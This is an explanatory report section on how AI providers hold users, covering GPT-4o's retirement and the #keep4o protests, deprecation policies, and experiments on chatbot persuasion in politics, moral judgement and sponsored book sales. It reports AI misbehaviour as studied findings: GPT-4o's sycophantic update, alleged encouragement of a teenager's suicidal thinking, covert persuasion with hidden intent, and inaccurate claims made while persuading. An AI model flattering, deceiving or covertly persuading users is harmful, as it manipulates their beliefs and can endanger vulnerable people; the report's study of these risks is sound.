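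The people who decide to leave a provider also aren't always the ones who do the work of switching. A consumer can weigh her irritation with an assistant against the evenings she would lose by replacing it. But when Hegseth decided to leave, the staff who had to rebuild the agents had no say. This can make organisations quicker to leave than their users would like. More often it probably makes them slower, since a purchasing department may never experience the irritation of a clerk who is stuck with a worse assistant.

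Low switching costs also make it easy to go back. Someone who deleted ChatGPT on Saturday could restore it on Monday with her history intact, so OpenAI had less to fear from each lost user than the uninstall figures suggest. The Pentagon's exit from Claude was slow, and it would face many of the same costs again if it returned after certifying new systems and retraining its staff.

The department is also better protected now that it uses several suppliers. Michael called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Most consumers could protect themselves the same way for free by keeping a second assistant and occasionally using it for real work, but fewer than half seem to divide their tasks like this.

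## What happens when a provider retires a model

People can lose a model without leaving its provider. Deprecation is the notice that a provider will withdraw a model, and retirement is the withdrawal. Both are routine. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for fourteen months, until 30 November 2026. OpenAI plans to end developers' access to GPT-5 on 11 December, sixteen months after its launch. Many users probably don't notice, because the assistant keeps its name and the new model is usually better.

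### Why providers retire models

Providers retire models mainly because of cost. A model can reply only while its parameters are in the memory of expensive chips, and a provider needs chips ready for every model it offers, however few people use it. Chips that sit half idle for an old model could be running the new one. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number.

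Providers also retire models for other reasons. OpenAI told developers in an email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose between them. Safety is another reason, since an old model keeps its faults unless the provider continues to correct them.

Users can't avoid a retirement by keeping a copy of the model. The ChatGPT app sends a user's words to OpenAI's computers and displays the reply, so the model never reaches the user's phone. Users can save their conversations with GPT-4o, but they can't use the saved text to run the model.

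### GPT-4o, from launch to withdrawal

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, including one that made it flatter users.

OpenAI attributes the flattery in that update to changes in how it trained the model. During training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company had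 no test for flattery in its release process at the time.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users the same day. It restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days, but on 2 September it announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could lose access to it when they were most upset.

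In November 2025, OpenAI had still not announced a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. It announced one on 29 January 2026 and removed the model fifteen days later. Business and education customers could keep using it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else could reopen old conversations, but a newer model would reply.

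OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had improved in the ways its admirers wanted. The usage figure is less persuasive than it looks because it included a huge number of free users, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was probably several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI said user feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the improved replacements for GPT-4o, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT 26 days after GPT-4o. Users who had settled on GPT-5.1 then had to adjust to another model.

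Developers kept some access to GPT-4o, but not to the version people had been talking to in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the closest version on 17 February 2026. The most recent fixed version still available to developers dated from November 2024, before several changes that users had come to like or had complained about.

### What the protesters wrote

Users protested GPT-4o's removal under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, while 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some did both. One user, who called the model's persona Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business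 and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

Lai also used word searches to examine how personal disappointment became a collective demand, scoring how strongly each post described a loss of choice and separately flagging language about rights and about grief or friendship. Of the posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Language about grief or friendship was about equally common in both groups.

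Only 31 posts used coercive words, so the 52% is a rough estimate. Part of the link may also come from overlapping vocabulary, because a complaint that a company forced a change on someone is already close to a complaint about consent.

Wu's study is much larger. It covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, sorted the posts by main subject. Of the 57,419 clear enough to classify, 15.3% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, and 14.9% were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. Yet in 28% of the posts where users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, they argued that nothing equivalent was available.

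The 2.3% figure may understate how many people considered leaving, because Wu assigned each post only one main subject, and a person who had moved happily to Claude had little reason to keep posting #keep4o. Wu has also not finished checking the model's coding against human judgement, and has published no such check for the main subjects.

Of the posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. Only 3.5% asked for the model to be preserved long-term or made available for independent use, for example by publishing its weights. OpenAI could have withdrawn restored access again, whereas it could not have taken back published weights.

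Reactions differed between languages. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours after the August removal. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes this to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships. The difference is large even for a small sample, but Naito didn't measure how the people posting defined themselves. Over 90% of the posts came from X, so the difference could instead reflect who uses X in each language and how they talk there.

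All three researchers sampled people who cared enough to post, so users who didn't mind the change, preferred GPT-5 or quietly left are mostly missing. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's accounts averaged ten posts each, so a few prolific protesters may have a large influence on the findings. People on X also write for an audience, and a eulogy attracts more attention than mild regret. A survey of everyone who used GPT-4o in its last month would show how common grief was, but only OpenAI could easily run one.

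### How Soulmate's users coped

When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users lost more than GPT-4o's users did, because the whole service disappeared. According to Lai's summary of a study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks on how they coped, some users described the closure as a deletion or a departure, others as a death. Users who thought of their companion as something portable, such as an idea or a set of data, tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in that app mourned it as gone for good.

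Lai thinks that most #keep4o protesters resembled the mourners. If Rui *was* GPT-4o, no other company could provide him, so the only remedy was to make OpenAI bring the model back. This may well explain why so few posts discussed moving to another provider. But GPT-4o's users also had a practical reason to protest that Soulmate's users lacked, because OpenAI was still in business, still had the model and had already given in to users once.

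People can also act without first deciding what a companion is. Rae, for example, found out how portable her companion Barry was by trying to move him.

### Were the newer models colder?

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors lacked its warmth. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by sending identical messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote fourteen conversations of ten turns each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, and ran each one five times per model. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

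The average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding risky advice (9.28 against 9.70). The most worrying result came from a conversation with a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

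The study doesn't show that the protesters imagined the change. Michael Keeman's company makes the AI judge, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to show. Every model also had instructions to be warm, and the scripted user never reacted to what the model said. GPT-5-mini is one of the smaller models of its generation, while paying customers who lost GPT-4o mostly moved to larger ones. Users could also miss a retired model's jokes, or the way it picked up a half-finished thought, which an empathy score might not capture.

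The crisis scores are more useful because they measure something users can't judge well. A person in distress may find a reply comforting and not realise it missed a warning sign.

### Safety and choice

OpenAI gave no safety reason when it retired GPT-4o, although it had already acknowledged that flattery could harm users' mental health and encourage them to rely too much on the model emotionally. According to Wu, OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o because the newer model reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon.

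The most serious accusations came from bereaved families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that the company had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, several of them over suicides. The allegations don't prove that GPT-4o caused these deaths, but they gave OpenAI a moral and a financial reason to retire the model.

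Users also had a reasonable case. They were mostly adults who had paid for a product and knew what they liked about it. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Some credited GPT-4o with relieving their anxiety or depression, and others worked better with it. Many resented being treated as deluded. In Wu's study, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to such stigma.

Users' fondness for GPT-4o is weak evidence that it was good for them, since users had also liked the flattering update when they tried it. That doubt applies much less to people who used the model to write advertising copy, and they also lost access when it was retired.

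Sending emotional conversations to another model was a more targeted safety measure, because it left GPT-4o available for everything else. But many protesters hated it because they wanted GPT-4o for those conversations. OpenAI also kept selling the model to subscribers for another six months and left a version available to developers for almost a year after that, which suggests that safety was not its main reason for the retirement.

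### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Researchers rely on hosted models too, and their results can become impossible to check when a provider retires one. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the main archive of research on language and computing. Of the papers published since 2023, nearly half used a closed model (one whose weights the company doesn't release) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the closed-model papers, or about a quarter of the whole archive.

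By June 2026, 72% of the papers that used closed models had used at least one version that its provider had since deprecated, and 34% had used one that no longer ran. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they had used from the three companies was still available. These figures are probably underestimates, because only 14% of mentions of closed models specified the exact version.

Suppose a team reports that GPT-4 detects sarcasm as well as people do. Another team wants to check, but the provider has retired GPT-4, so they test a successor and get a worse result. The second team can't tell whether the original finding was a fluke or the successor is worse at detecting sarcasm. If the first team saved GPT-4's answers, others can check that team's calculations, but they can't test the model on new sentences.

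A model's retirement matters less for some findings than for others. A claim about how one model behaved in 2024 may be of little interest once nobody uses it. But researchers often want to learn about language models in general, and Dong and colleagues argue that much of what the field believes about them is really about one company's products.

Open-weight models avoid this problem, and about 54% of papers since 2023 used at least one. Slightly fewer used a closed model, and many used both. Dong and colleagues recommend that researchers who need a closed model either name an open-weight substitute and report how it performs, or publish the closed model's answers.

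Research on GPT-4o's retirement faces the same problem. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o mini and the last text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that, outsiders will have little chance of repeating Keeman and Keeman's comparison or sorting Wu's posts with the same model.

### What providers promise

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may act faster if safety or the law requires it. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 but three for the last text versions of GPT-4o, and did not explain the difference in its notice. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but someone like Rae could not come close to affording this.

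Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and has lately given little more. Claude Opus 4.5 will get exactly 60. For its newest models, Anthropic also lists a date before which it doesn't expect to retire them, generally a year after release. A year is short for a cautious customer. If certifying a military system takes 12 to 18 months, as one Pentagon contractor estimated, the model in it could be retired before the system is certified. Google's terms of service entitle its cloud customers to a minimum period before a model is retired, according to Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*.

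OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these minimum notice periods for developers. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o in ChatGPT got no real notice in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in preserving old models. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment, the needs of researchers and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

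Preserved weights don't help a user unless Anthropic chooses to run them, and its promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company does. There is also a case against keeping every model. *On model weight preservation* discusses a hypothetical model that turns out to be able to help build biological weapons. Keeping its weights might be reckless if thieves could steal them or the model could copy itself elsewhere.

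Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its Claude app, partly because so many people loved it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made no such promise for its other models. Still, Anthropic evidently thought it could afford to keep a popular old model less than six weeks before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI could perhaps have charged GPT-4o's admirers enough to cover the cost of keeping it, though it would still have faced the safety problem and the lawsuits.

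### A louder protest and fewer users

In Wu's data, posting peaked around the February retirement, which went ahead despite the protest. An earlier, smaller protest had led OpenAI to reverse the August removal. The number of people affected had probably changed more between the two than how strongly they felt. In August, OpenAI had removed the model that most of its customers were using the day before. By February, nearly all of them had stopped using it, so OpenAI could retire it despite the objections of the rest.

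Two weeks' notice may have helped OpenAI as well. If Lai is right that coercion provokes demands for rights, a warning should make a retirement easier to accept. But people still posted objections after the warning, and the two removals differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what changed OpenAI's decision.

Naito fears that providers may keep a faulty model in service to avoid a backlash from users attached to it. The August reversal is consistent with that fear. The February retirement suggests that attachment doesn't prevent a retirement for long, provided that most users can be persuaded to move while the old model is still available. If so, providers can more easily withdraw a dangerous model, but protest is also less likely to restrain them.

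Retiring a model can also make it easier for users to leave its provider. Suppose a user would pay $200 to keep talking to GPT-4o and $50 to avoid the trouble of moving her files. While GPT-4o is available only from OpenAI, switching to Claude costs her $250. Once OpenAI retires it, she has lost the $200 whether she stays or goes, so switching costs only $50. She also has a grievance against OpenAI for retiring a model she was attached to.

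Some protesters reacted this way. One told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the removal was a "really great way to lose our trust forever", and another wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cancelled. ChatGPT's web traffic stayed within its usual range that spring, so either too few cancelled to visibly affect it, or those who did kept using ChatGPT for other things.

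## Influence over beliefs and moral values

A provider has leverage over beliefs if it can change what users think is true or right by changing how its assistant behaves. A model's ability to persuade when instructed, its effect on opinions in ordinary use, and its provider's intentions are separate matters. A model could be very persuasive but be used mostly to correct spreadsheets. It could also change opinions that nobody at the company meant to influence, as the flattering GPT-4o update did when it validated users' doubts. And a provider that wanted to promote a view might fail because users argued back or never raised the subject.

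Most experiments measure what models can do under orders. Fewer come close to ordinary use, and none can measure a company's intentions.

### How a provider shapes an answer

A woman might ask an assistant whether her city should bring in rent control. Post-training may have made the model tend not to take sides, but the system prompt can override that tendency.

An AI assistant has to choose which facts to mention. One reply might explain that rent control keeps sitting tenants in their homes, and another that it discourages new building. Both could be accurate yet leave users with opposite impressions. Refusals can also favour one side, for example if the assistant will draft a letter to the council supporting rent control but not one opposing it.

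Before chatbots, search engines could already influence people's beliefs through their selection of results. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes an experiment in which researchers arranged search results to favour one answer to whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of participants who held the favoured view rose from 135 to 159.

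A chatbot can shift people's preferences by changing its emphasis, even when the facts stay the same. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same budget information, but one framed it in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases and one neutrally. People's preferences moved towards the frame they had heard. Some people moved the other way, including a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts and over half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. The researchers call this a backfire effect, but some of these shifts may be chance, because people often change their answers slightly when asked the same question twice. About a third of the original recruits dropped out or didn't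 qualify for the analysis.

### Models with orders to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with three experiments covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

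The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than that. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or three to four points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger study is more likely to detect a difference of three points.

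The effect of post-training is the most important result for the lock-in argument. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that differed only in their post-training. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. OpenAI's changes made GPT-4o over a third more persuasive under the same name, though the company presumably didn't set out to make it better at arguing about British politics.

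The researchers also tried to make chatbots more persuasive by training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the second model chose one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect of two open-weight models, but only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Persuasive skill therefore requires few resources, and a large provider's main advantage is that people already talk to its assistant.

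Instructions mattered almost as much as training. Researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

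Giving models a participant's views, or training them on details such as age and party, increased their persuasiveness by a surprisingly small average of 0.4 points. This is some evidence against the fear that an assistant's memory will make it irresistible. But a short questionnaire provides far less information about someone than three years of their conversations, and advice from a familiar assistant, like advice from a friend, can be persuasive for reasons other than how well it fits the person.

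Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling one model to make things up increased its false claims but not its persuasiveness. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

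Combining the most effective persuasion methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in the resulting conversations would be inaccurate. A provider that used these methods would therefore leave evidence, since outsiders can check claims even when they can't see a system prompt.

### Candidates, advertisements and petitions

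People's opinions of politicians are harder to move. In a companion study in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The models persuaded opponents more than existing supporters, and were more persuasive when discussing policies than personalities. They made more false claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

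The same team found much larger effects, of more than ten points, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had heard a lot about Trump and probably little about psychedelics policy. If that explains the difference, a provider has the most influence over questions its users have barely considered, and users are also least likely to notice a slant on those questions.

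Two or three points is still more than most campaigning achieves. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. But comparing figures from separate studies is risky, so Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both methods on the same issue. Their two experiments involved 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

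In the first experiment, the models argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. A video advertisement making that case raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a model raised it by 20.3. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive (22.4 points) and Grok 4 the least (18.8). Models arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the result of an earlier study instead. The advertisement in that study had shifted opinion by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the participants.

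The models had far more time to persuade people than the advertisements, which lasted between 30 and 60 seconds. The median conversation ran to seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show which method has the more lasting effect. The extra time is a real advantage for a provider because its users already choose to spend that time with its chatbot, though they rarely use it to discuss topics such as tuition fees.

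Chen and colleagues also found that the same instructions on how to persuade affect models differently. Telling models to use facts and evidence reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, but slightly increased that of the other three models in the first experiment. No model in that experiment refused to persuade people. A provider could train its model to refuse such requests from outsiders and still use the model to persuade people itself.

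*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested persuasion with real British petitions instead of survey opinions. Models persuaded people to sign while under instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade them. Signing a petition takes more commitment than changing a survey answer, but much less than changing one's vote.

### Moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant then discussed four situations with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with another that talked about something other than morality.

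The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and were 6.8 two weeks later, when 47 participants returned. Low ratings, which only 26 of those participants had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings barely changed for the situations participants had discussed with the other chatbot. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

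This design has a serious weakness. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people rate again, even without persuasion. The control situations had average ratings close to 5.5, so they had much less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled this explanation out, but a more convincing experiment would have the chatbot push some high ratings higher.

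The paper also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, though the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones. Effects on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer were weak and inconsistent. Someone who now rates nepotism 6.8 instead of 7.5 has changed her judgement of one manager, but she may hold the same values as before. The study alone is weak evidence that chatbots change people's values, but it is a reason to run a larger one.

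### Influence without orders to persuade

Outside experiments, assistants are rarely instructed to persuade people. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by having British adults talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Some spoke to a version instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and others to a version instructed to maintain that it had gone too far, but neither version was instructed to persuade. A third version had no assigned position, and a control group recorded their own views without talking to GPT-4o. The analysis included 616 people.

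On an 11-point scale, the version assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that position, compared with the control group. The version assigned the opposing position moved people only 0.38 points towards it. The version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, so a model can shift opinion in a particular direction without being told to take a side.

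GPT-4o also argued differently depending on its position. It addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but of only 25% when it argued the opposite. It also hedged and changed the subject more often in the latter case. Participants still rated the two versions about equally persuasive. A provider may therefore find it easier to strengthen a model's existing leanings than to reverse them with a line in the system prompt.

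GPT-4o flattered people or avoided challenging them in at least 87% of conversations under every set of instructions. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and changes of opinion, but they had few conversations without it to compare. They tested only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. There may also be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, or people may have been reluctant to express that view. The result doesn't show that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to promote feminism.

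Many people who never discuss politics with an assistant still use one to write. *IssueBench* (2025) is a set of about 2.5 million prompts for detecting political slant in what assistants write for them. It combines 3,916 templates for writing requests, taken from real conversations, with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. *IssueBench* warns that if a popular model tended to write negatively about AI regulation, for example, it could turn its users and eventually the public against such regulation.

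Experiments make that worry plausible. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, according to The Transmitter, and most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Suggestions from the assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as plain text, partly because people put the suggested views into their own writing. But Science News'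 *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that suggestions could influence even people who ignored them.

These experiments connect practical reliance to influence over beliefs. Someone who uses an assistant only to finish her sentences has no reason to be on guard against political bias in its suggestions. But the researchers built the bias into the suggestions, so the experiments show what a slanted assistant could do. They don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are.

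### When users suspect a bias

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had warned the people who used the biased writing assistants both before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped".

A different kind of warning had more effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to correct the belief truthfully. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

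Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% with one. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more, argued more, trusted AI less and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

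The warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so part of the 1.20-point fall could be the same drift towards the middle that may have affected the moral ratings. If 0.2 points were drift, the warning would have removed about a third of the real persuasion.

The content of the warnings probably explains much of the difference from the writing experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general notice that models have biases which AI companies try to correct, and it had significantly less effect than the partisan warnings. People seem to care little that an assistant is biased unless they hear that it is biased against them. It is also easier to argue with a chatbot that openly disagrees than with a suggested ending to one's own sentence.

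This offers some protection against a provider that openly takes sides, but people can become suspicious without good evidence of bias. Democrats and Republicans in the experiment received opposite warnings about the same model, and both groups became harder to persuade. A politician could use such warnings to discredit an assistant that gives accurate answers.

### From experiments to a whole population

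People in these experiments talked about politics because researchers paid them to take part. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) notes that real-world effects may be limited by how willing people are to have long, demanding political conversations. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

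Other differences could make influence stronger in daily life. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas ordinary users may assume that their assistant has no agenda. Ordinary users also return to their assistant for years, and a single conversation can't show whether hundreds of slight nudges add up, cancel out or stop working after the first few.

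A small calculation shows how much depends on these unknowns. Suppose a country has 100 million voters, 40 million of whom use the same assistant, and the provider instructs it to favour Yes in a referendum. The number of votes it changes is

votes changed = users × share who discuss the referendum with it × share of those who switch

If 10% of the assistant's 40 million users discuss the referendum with it, and 3% of those switch from No to Yes, 120,000 votes change. Each switch takes a vote from No and adds one to Yes, so the gap between them changes by 240,000 votes. If everyone votes, that is about a quarter of a percentage point, enough to decide only a very close referendum.

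Of the three numbers, a provider could look up only the number of users in advance. The 3% is a guess. On immigration, Chen and colleagues increased support by about 20 percentage points. If two-fifths of that lasted a month, as in the British experiments, 8% of people would still have changed sides. But people change a survey answer more readily than a vote. The assistant would change 4,000 votes if 1% of users discussed the referendum and 1% of those switched, and 1.6 million if half discussed it and 8% of those switched.

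The calculation also leaves out any response from the other side. The No campaign would respond, and a journalist who discovered the instruction could turn many voters against the provider's side. An average shift in opinion also doesn't measure how many people switch sides. If a conversation moves every opponent's support for Yes from 20 points out of 100 to 23, the average rises by three points but no vote changes. Multiplying three points by a billion users therefore gives an alarming number even if almost no one acts differently.

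### Whether rival assistants cancel out

If one assistant leans left and another leans right, their effects on public opinion might cancel out, but only if they have similar numbers of users and are similarly persuasive. In Zou's American survey, ChatGPT was the primary assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%. If each moved its primary users by three points, in opposite directions, the average opinion of all users would still move by about one point in ChatGPT's direction, and the two groups would end up six points further apart.

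An assistant's number of users affects its overall influence on beliefs more than its skill at persuasion does. Claude's advantage over Grok in persuading people about immigration was less than four percentage points, while the largest assistants have many times more users than the smallest.

Rival assistants protect a person from the influence of any one of them only if she asks more than one the same question. People who use two assistants may ask one about code and the other about everything else, and so never compare their answers. Comparing answers also helps less if the assistants share a slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found language models tend to lean left when they discuss American politics. A second model may therefore repeat the slant of the first.

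## Commercial and political pressure on providers

A provider that can change what people believe or buy still needs a reason to do so. Advertisers would pay for a recommendation, and a company that earns more when people talk longer has a reason to keep them talking. Owners and employees have their own political views. Governments can threaten a provider with new laws or offer it contracts.

### Paid recommendations

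Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people who often read e-books choose a Kindle book to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. In the first of two experiments, 22.4% of participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a conversational agent instructed to persuade them to take one.

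The instruction to sell seems to have mattered much more than the conversation. A third group talked to an agent that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and only 26.8% chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than with search. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were about equally persuasive.

In the second experiment, some participants were warned that the agent would promote certain books, and each of those books was labeled "Sponsored". 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant drop. Other participants talked to an agent instructed to hide its intent, and 40.7% of them chose a sponsored book. Hiding the sales pitch halved its effect, measured against the 20% expected by chance, but also made it hard to spot, since only 14.6% of this group reported noticing any bias.

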